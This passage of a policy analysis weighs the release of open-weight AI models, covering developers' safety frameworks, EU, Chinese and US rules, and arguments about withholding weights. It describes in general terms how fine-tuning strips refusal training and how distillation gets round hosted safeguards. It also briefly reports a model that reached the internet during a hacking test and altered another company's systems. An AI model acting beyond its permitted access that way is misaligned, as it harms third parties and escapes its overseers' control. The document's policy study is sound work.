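Meta also made the model easy to run privately. It advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class to run on two desktop computers, Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight the model would need about 1.6 terabytes, so users have to compress it. Two such machines are expensive, but a small business or a determined individual could buy them. The cost of computing, which version 2 lets Meta count as a barrier, is therefore a weak one. Seven platforms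 also offered the model as a service on the first day.

The model is also easy to customise. Meta recommends TorchTitan, a training program, and PyTorch's announcement lists support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Businesses need these tools to adapt the model to their work, but OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to make a worst-case version of gpt-oss. Similar programs were already freely available, so Meta's support mainly adds convenience.

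The announcement has three sentences about the safety of the release. Meta wrote that it gave Muse Spark Open "additional safety post-training" because open weights carry their own considerations. It reported that the results showed strong safeguards in the categories it measured, and that the model met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, as its framework was called by October. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

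### What the October announcement leaves unexplained

The additional post-training may well make the unmodified model refuse more often. Finding out whether it hinders a deliberate attacker would require testing the model after further training, and the announcement does not mention any such tests.

Nor does it give a rating before mitigation. Muse Spark was High in chemistry and biology in April, and Meta described version 1.1 as an improvement on it. It would be surprising if version 1.2 had dropped below the threshold without some change to its training data. There are several ways in which Meta could have reached its decision:

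- The tests may have put the unmitigated model at moderate after all, perhaps because Meta had refined them since April.
- Meta may have found that the additional training survived fine-tuning, which would be an important result, since no other developer has publicly shown this for a model of that size.
- It may have judged that comparable open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, left little marginal risk.
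- It may have changed the rule when it renamed the framework.

Each of these would have different implications for Meta's next release. If marginal risk was the deciding factor, Meta could publish stronger models whenever a rival did so first, and would have no reason to wait for better safeguards. If the training was found to resist tampering, Meta could publish more capable models even when no rival had. A lower rating would be weak evidence about future models, which are likely to be stronger in biology.

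The announcement also does not explain how the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework differs from version 2. In version 2, Meta promised to publish a justification for every change and record it in a change log, so any difference in the rules for open weights should be traceable. The clauses to compare would be the requirement to train a model further in dangerous subjects, the assumption that attackers can continue the training, and the condition that a High model's risk fall to moderate.

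Meta could settle most of these questions by publishing Muse Spark Open's chemistry and biology scores without refusals, the same scores after further training in those subjects, and its refusal rate after an attacker has fine-tuned it, with the amount of data and computing used. Outsiders can also run these tests, and Meta counts independent testing among the benefits of open release. If they found that the model was High after all, Meta could use the result when deciding about Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights it still controlled when it released the model in September.

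## Other open-weight developers and the law

Meta's framework contains a stricter test for models whose weights Meta may publish. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also publish weights and have safety frameworks, but none has made a comparable promise about open releases. Most of the large Chinese developers have no published framework. Binding rules cover some of the gap, mainly in the European Union.

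### Google's exception for open releases

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, the framework requires Google to judge, before deploying it externally, that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google must also protect the weights against theft to a recommended standard, which for biology and hacking includes defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

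Google makes an exception to its security condition for open release. The recommended protection is unnecessary if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Some exception is needed, since there is no point in guarding weights that the company is about to publish. But Google gives no method for weighing benefits against risks and sets no upper limit on the exception, which covers even a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. For that level, Google recommends its strictest security and writes that unrestricted access "could be catastrophic" without an effective defence.

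The deployment condition has no such exception, so a version of Gemma at a Critical Capability Level would still need safeguards that work. Google's examples are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, patching of known bypasses, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws. Of these, only safety training is built into the weights, and Google acknowledges that releasing weights may allow "the removal of any safeguards". Under these terms, such a model should stay closed.

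Google defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, but it can consider other companies' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google considers the marginal risk of its own release likely to be low.

Google's tests try to draw out a model's full ability with extra computing power, supporting software and "other augmentations". Unlike Meta, Google does not promise to test a model before release by fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

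### Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia's framework dates from August 2025. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, write that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model. They score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other quantities from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers meaning more risk, so the maximum score is 64. A hypothetical hazard can show how publishing the weights changes a score. The hazard has a low probability (2), develops rapidly (1) and follows a uniform pattern (1). If Nvidia hosts the model, it can cut the hazard short (0.5) and detect it easily in its logs (0.5), which gives 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5. On downloaded copies the hazard is permanent (2) and hard to detect (1), which gives 2 ×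 3 × 2 = 12. The frequency would probably rise as well, because some users would remove the refusals.

Nvidia's example is a model that can spread disinformation. Nvidia lowers the score from 49 to 5 by blocking toxic prompts, limiting request rates and adding a hidden watermark. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out all three. Other measures in the framework, such as identity checks, reverting to an earlier version and, as a last resort, "full market removal or deletion of the model", also apply only to Nvidia's own service.

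According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Nvidia's framework has conditions for halting development but neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment. The lack of deployment conditions is a serious omission for a company that publishes weights, because it cannot reverse a release.

Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia had no frontier models under development, defining a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models. In June 2026 the company released the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that Nvidia (2026) calls "frontier-scale". The two statements are compatible, since a very large model can still be less capable than the best hosted ones. But under the 2025 definition, an open-weight model that stays a few months behind never counts as frontier, however dangerous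 it becomes. It could still fall into the highest of Nvidia's five ordinary risk categories, which covers models with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities". An independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, would then have to approve its release.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has no rule for open release. It mentions open-weight models only as part of the baseline for judging how much a model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Its general rules would still make some open releases difficult. A model rated High before mitigation must have encrypted weights, with access limited to core research, safety and security staff, which is impossible if anyone can download them. Microsoft also writes that it will tailor security to the way it makes a model available, which could be read as allowing different requirements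 for open releases.

Microsoft's testing rule is closer to Meta's. When Microsoft assesses a model in depth, it fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools to bring out dangerous abilities, and scales its effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The rule applies whether or not Microsoft plans to publish the weights.

Microsoft's fine-tuned versions of other companies' models come under the framework only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A model like WizardLM-2, which Microsoft built on Mistral's weights and then tried to withdraw, would probably fall outside the framework, though Microsoft's general AI rules would cover it.

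### Chinese developers and Mistral

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), reviewers found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and urged the French developer Mistral to publish a full one. For safety frameworks, they gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index does not cover Moonshot, which has no known published framework. None of these five companies was among the twelve that METR listed in December 2025.

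A company without a framework can still take precautions. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Z.ai also produced a risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence only up to 3 June, credited Z.ai with some means of responding to incidents. Outsiders still have no rule they could use to predict which models Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek would refuse to publish.

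The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed an industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments.

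### Chinese national guidance

China's official guidance discusses open models more than the companies' own policies do. The national AI Safety Governance Framework is not legally binding. Version 2.0, from 2025, focuses much more on open-source models than the first version did because Chinese developers were releasing so many of them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also says more about catastrophic risks, while the government still generally supports open models. By September 2026 the standards body TC260 had produced version 3.0, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered that month.

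The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, also working with Concordia AI, has published a separate framework that sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced AI. It would affect Moonshot's or DeepSeek's releases only if those companies adopted it.

China's binding rules mainly address problems other than the loss of safeguards when weights are openly released. The 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, but Özcan and colleagues say they mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a 2025 revision of the cybersecurity law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for AI developers.

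State-linked bodies also test models. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine of them medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of its results are anonymous, so they are of limited use to anyone choosing a model to download.

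According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories said in 2026 that they felt no government pressure to close their models. However, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions, which could affect open releases more than any of the safety guidance.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers must give technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office and to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Constantin explains that Article 53 exempts open-source models from the documentation duties but still requires the copyright policy and the training summary.

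To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must not prohibit commercial use or set thresholds for users. Muse Glimmer and Inkling should qualify because they use Apache 2.0, which meets this condition. Kimi K3 probably does not, because its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't either, because of its limited commercial terms. The exemption does not depend on whether a model's safeguards survive release.

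The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the preamble, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model. This makes sense, because open weights help outsiders study a dangerous model but do not make it less dangerous. The final training run of gpt-oss used about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, by a rough calculation from OpenAI's 2.1 million hours on H100 processors at about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

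Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. According to the preamble, this notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because the developer may find it harder to comply after release. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which it need not do for ordinary open-source models. If Kimi K3 passes the threshold, as its size suggests, Moonshot must meet all these requirements, although it has no published framework.

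The law puts fewer duties on people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A start-up that publishes an "uncensored" version of GLM-5.3 would therefore not usually take on those duties, although other laws may apply to what it sells.

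### What the Code of Practice expects

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Mistral reportedly agreed to sign and Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide which risks they will accept. The chapter asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and clever prompts. How robust these must be depends on how the developer plans to distribute the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code recognises that open models are difficult to monitor after release. The Code therefore directs their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and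 warnings to downstream users. One safeguard it gives as an example is withholding the weights at first.

Read literally, this standard is demanding. A developer cannot reasonably call refusal training robust against fine-tuning when fine-tuning on a single prompt can undo it. If a model is dangerous without its refusals, the developer would need better evidence, such as a worst-case fine-tuning test, or would have to keep the weights private. But signatories choose their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the same process and reach different decisions about the same model.

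The Code's duty to protect weights from theft lasts only until the developer publishes them. The duty also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so, as in Google's framework, one company's open release can reduce what others have to do.

### The US voluntary review and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law on when a developer may publish weights. A June 2026 executive order, number 14409 according to Forkast, began a classified model-evaluation process focused on hacking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

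MacCarthy wrote in August that the resulting review programme "apparently" leaves out open-weight models. Little else about the programme is public, so the exclusion is reported, not confirmed by a published rule. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign began in response to officials' suggestions that they might restrict Chinese open models, and he thinks exempting all open models from review went too far.

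Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

One argument for excluding open models is that users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approve. MacCarthy replies that people can do the same to a hosted model by fine-tuning it or by training a copy on the hosted model's answers. The comparison is weak because a provider can watch for both and stop offering fine-tuning. His example from Meta is more persuasive. During a hacking test, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems, and the model altered another company's internal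 systems. No attacker had removed its safeguards. A review could look for such behaviour whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. Meta published the weights of the next version in October.

Reviewing an open model before release is also practical. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills while Moonshot was still hosting it, before the planned publication of the weights on 27 July. They could report what they found, but Moonshot still decided whether to publish.

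The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was signed on 29 September 2026 and is also voluntary. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

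Four of those companies publish weights, so their auditors could examine open releases. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, will determine whether the auditors must do so. The six do not include Amazon, whose Ergo was the strongest American open-weight model in early December, or any Chinese developer.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the law, these larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how they set risk thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore face a penalty, so the wording of Meta's or Google's rules on open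 weights matters legally.

The law has no exemption for open-weight models. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so an open release counts as deployment. The developer must publish a report no later than the release, and a large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If Muse Spark Open took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Meta's promise of a full evaluation report "soon" would not meet this requirement on its own, although the model card might.

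SB 53 also restricts one kind of marginal-risk argument. Information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information in a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not Kimi K3. The law requires companies to have a rule for when a model is too dangerous to publish and to follow it, but lets them choose the rule.

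*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main federal proposals that would go further. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

The most important difference between these bills for open-weight models is timing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, when blocking it would still work. Blocking a model after its release would affect only download sites, cloud hosts and the developer's own service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts would have to decide how far that liability extends to copies that strangers have fine-tuned. Representative Lori Trahan's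 FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave more to the regulator's judgement.

### Duties after an incident

A developer still has legal duties after it publishes the weights, mainly to report incidents. The EU's Code and California's law set reporting deadlines that run from when the developer learns of an incident.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
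|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
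| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

A hosted provider can often learn of an incident from its own logs. The developer of an open-weight model may have to wait for a victim, a journalist or the police to trace the harm to its model, and if nobody does, the reporting deadline never starts.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also a poor fit for open weights. It includes unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence permits modification, an attacker who fine-tunes the model has not done anything unauthorised in this sense. Other parts of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, could still cover the case.

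Under the Code, signatories send further reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The developer of a hosted model could do that by patching or withdrawing it. With open weights, the flawed copies remain in use, so it isn't obvious when the incident is over. The AI Act also requires developers to report possible corrective measures, and the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, those steps would affect only the developer's own service and download page.

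In September 2025, China's TC260 published emergency response guidelines that classify and grade AI security incidents and describe how to respond to them. Their common vocabulary would help a developer and a hosting company coordinate, but they are practice guidelines and create no duty of their own.

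## The argument for withholding weights and the replies to it

Frameworks and laws mostly leave developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. The case for keeping such a model's weights private rests on four premises:

1. Without its safeguards, the model would add substantially to a catastrophic threat, such as a pandemic that someone starts deliberately.
2. Filters, monitoring and other safeguards around the model do not survive an open-weight release.
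3. Nobody has shown that a safeguard inside the model lasts against a realistic attacker.
4. Nobody can undo the release.

Therefore, the developer should withhold the weights.

AISI came close to this argument in July 2026, when it wrote that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It did not recommend withholding such models, and described the challenge as balancing security against real benefits. The conclusion also assumes that the harm avoided outweighs what people lose when the weights stay private. The argument applies only to models that satisfy the first premise, and most open-weight models do not.

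### Similar models may already be public

The first premise fails if an attacker can already download something just as useful. Thinking Machines reasoned this way when it published Inkling. It fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests and gave four outside organisations early access. Neither step revealed dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make familiar harms easier to carry out. Two models with equal test scores can differ in that respect.

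Such comparisons are less common than the argument requires. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), most research at the time did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. The result also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed hosted ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because public questions end up in training data. A company that uses public tests to check whether rival open models already match its own hosted model could therefore underestimate its lead and be falsely reassured.

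The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.10%, and that developers accept a release if it adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the risk from everything already public. Ten releases that each add 0.05 points would all pass, and together they would raise the yearly risk to 0.60%. If the developers instead measured from the original 0.10% and allowed a total increase of 0.20 points, they would stop after the fourth release, at 0.30%.

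Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound in this way, and advise developers to periodically review whether their release threshold still fits. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI based its gpt-oss decision on "a moving target", without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

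One weakness of a fixed baseline is that a company that keeps to it cannot stop its rivals from publishing. Suppose, in the same example, that a competitor will publish an equally capable model three months later. The first company then prevents only 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 percentage points of risk by withholding its weights. But the competitor can make the same calculation about the first company. If both withheld their weights for two years, they would prevent 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points, eight times as much. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide for a government or a group of companies that could agree on a common limit, though it is a reasonable one for a company that cannot influence its rivals.

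It is also unclear whether any model adds much to the risk of biological weapons. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that information may not be the highest barrier to making a weapon, since someone still needs laboratory equipment and skill to produce the agent. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He admits there are few precedents to judge from and writes that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to emerge. That change would come too late for weights already published.

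### Hosted models fail too

The second and third premises are hard to dispute as descriptions of open weights, so critics argue instead that hosted models are not much safer. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and persistent attackers often got past Muse Spark's content rules. Tse and colleagues add that customers can override a hosted model's guardrails through some providers' fine-tuning services.

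People can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The copy runs without the original provider's filters. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation earlier in the year and that the Trump administration has vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that do it. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If distillation works well enough, withholding weights only delays the spread of a dangerous ability.

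How much protection hosting still gives depends on how often its safeguards fail and how much stronger the hosted models are. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gives evidence on the second for hacking, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve attacking a component of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their system-level safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder. K3's score is about 42% of that average, so, very roughly, K3 is more useful to an attacker than a hosted model whose safeguards let through less than 42% of what the attacker could otherwise achieve with it.

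That calculation treats all progress on a task as equally valuable. K3 never became able to run code of its choosing on the target, while the leading models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3 as tested would not help an attacker who needs that ability, and such an attacker would prefer a hosted model with even a small hole in its safeguards. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's lag. If so, copying a model's answers transfers its general ability better than its hardest skills, and hosting protects those skills for longer than its general ability.

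A direct measurement of how much hosted safeguards matter would compare two equally skilled groups with the same time and money, one using a hosted service with every safeguard running, including account bans, and the other using downloaded weights. In 2024, NTIA considered the difference unclear for chemical and biological weapons, though it thought hosted models' protections might turn out to add a good deal. Tests of refusals are narrower. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). CAISI tried only prompts, so the result has little bearing on people who run the model themselves.

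Providers that withhold weights can also choose to give up some safeguards. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. Meta would then be unable to monitor usage, but it could still correct or withdraw the model.

### Whom withholding delays

If withholding weights buys time, its value depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, from defenders with few resources. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. Publishing the weights then raises a group's expected ability at time t by

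gain = q · e^(−λt)

where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), publishing it adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected ability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders', so withholding it holds the defenders back more. Opportunistic attackers, who act mainly when access is easy, gain nearly the full 1 because they have almost no other route and their rate is therefore close to zero. Publication can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. If their rates were 0.2 and 1.5 respectively, it would add about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected ability.

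Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with ordinary safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3%, hosting alone in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, hosting alone did best in 32.3% of cases and publishing with ordinary safeguards in 33.4%. The expected loss from a catastrophe is an input, so the model cannot be used to settle disagreements about how likely one is.

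The safeguarded option does well partly because Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter many casual attackers. That assumption may be generous, since a casual attacker can download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

### Old models may stop mattering

The fourth premise is true of the files, but the danger they pose can fade as software makers fix the flaws that a model can find and attackers move on to newer models. Only the fixes are reassuring. If attackers abandon an old open model for a stronger one, the old model seems harmless only because the stronger one is more dangerous.

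The danger fades faster in some fields than in others. A browser flaw stops being useful once people install the fix, though GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model can exploit the flaw before then. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't expire in this way. Zuckerberg proposes limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. Both would make an old model less useful to an attacker, but only once governments have acted.

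Tse and colleagues emphasise that a developer can open a private model later but cannot close a published one. This is a reason to wait, because a model that is too dangerous to publish now can become acceptable as defences improve. Thinking Machines expects this to happen with some models. Waiting deprives people of the model's benefits in the meantime, and these may be large.

### What people gain from open weights

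Defenders of computer systems can examine sensitive data with an open-weight model without sending the data to another company. NTIA gives the example of Security-BERT, a privacy-preserving model for detecting threats. Defenders can also adapt a model to their own systems, and no provider can refuse their requests, as one did when Hugging Face was under attack. Zuckerberg argues that giving people hacking skills is how society secures the many systems that large security teams never look at.

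Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open weights. Thinking Machines credits them with the discoveries that a single internal direction controls refusal and that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. These are some of the main findings behind the third premise, so without open-weight models, researchers would have known less about how fragile refusal training is, including in hosted models.

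The commercial case for open weights is about price and independence. Commey cites Meta's statement that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for roughly half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and professions that commercial developers neglect. A downloaded copy also keeps working whatever its developer later decides.

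### Zuckerberg's argument about power

Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026 defends openness with an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity. He argues that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. In his view, safety has to come from people and institutions that check one another, which they can do only if all of them have powerful AI. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

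He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone did, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, where widely available AI would help everyone harden their systems.

The analogy is weaker for attacks than for lawsuits. The two sides in a lawsuit argue the same case before the same judge, whereas an attacker chooses the time and the target, and may need only one flaw among thousands that the defender has to fix. Zuckerberg replies that police, armies and other defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. His reply is plausible for hacking in the long run but less persuasive for pathogens, because a stronger model does not by itself produce and distribute a vaccine.

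Wide access does not always require open weights. Meta plans to reach billions of people through agents that it hosts. Publishing the weights also makes users independent of Meta, which can no longer monitor, alter or cut off their copies. Supporters of withholding see this loss of control as the danger. The disagreement is therefore partly about whom to trust with that control, and better safeguards would not resolve it. Someone who fears a government or a company more than a terrorist can accept all four premises and still want the weights published.

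Two published criticisms concern superintelligence more than open weights. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising these systems but not about people losing control of them. Wide distribution would not help much if the systems themselves were the threat. But that is mainly an objection to building such systems, and Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than hosting does.

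Zuckerberg himself has left room for exceptions. According to Fortune (2025), he said on a 2024 podcast that publishing models might become unsafe after a significant change in their capabilities. In the 2026 essay he gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between open and closed release, and propose release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues propose a version with three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

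Tse and colleagues would place an open-weight model in a higher-risk zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted model, because more people can modify it and nobody oversees its use. They also consider how well society can defend itself, so a model could move from yellow to green as defenses improve.

Tiers bind only the developers that adopt them. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A developer also cannot enforce a change of tier after publishing a model. If the model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures for the rest of society to take.

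### Vetted access to weights

Özcan and colleagues suggest that in dangerous fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access. Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to be able to study a model's internals before the public can. This would preserve much of the research benefit of open weights while excluding most attackers.

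The developer cannot make the recipients keep the weights secret. If 20 organisations hold copies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200 organisations it is about 87%. The 1% figure is invented, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before its official release. Researchers could work on the developer's own machines instead, which would reduce the risk of a leak, but they would again need the developer's permission.

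### Delay until defences are ready

Thinking Machines would move from limited access through monitored public access towards open weights, choosing at each stage "the most open option the evidence supports". Casper and colleagues also want developers to experiment with partial access before a full release. AISI regards the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

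A head start works only if defenders finish their preparations before the attackers get the capability. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and a head start of that length would succeed about 7% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and adversaries fast (4), even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

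The developer cannot make defenders use the time or stop a rival from publishing first. Thinking Machines also concedes that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

Zuckerberg would rather avoid delay, and warns that the United States could lose its lead if it waits even a month. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials can start securing critical systems earlier. That would help a power grid more than a small hospital, which would still have to wait for someone to fix its old software.

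### Withholding above a threshold

The narrowest position is to publish most models and withhold only those above a stated level of danger. Tse and colleagues' red zone is one such rule. Meta's and Google's frameworks come close to it but do not rule out open release altogether. OpenAI argued in the US Senate in 2023 for licensing or registration of the most capable models, which would let a government set the threshold.

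Commey objects that ability alone is an incomplete test, because two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if attackers can easily find a substitute for one but not the other. A single threshold also gives a company reason to publish a model that falls just below it. Without a law, the company both sets the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. Even if the company judges honestly, someone may later find a better way to fine-tune the published model and take it past the threshold, when the company can no longer withhold the weights.
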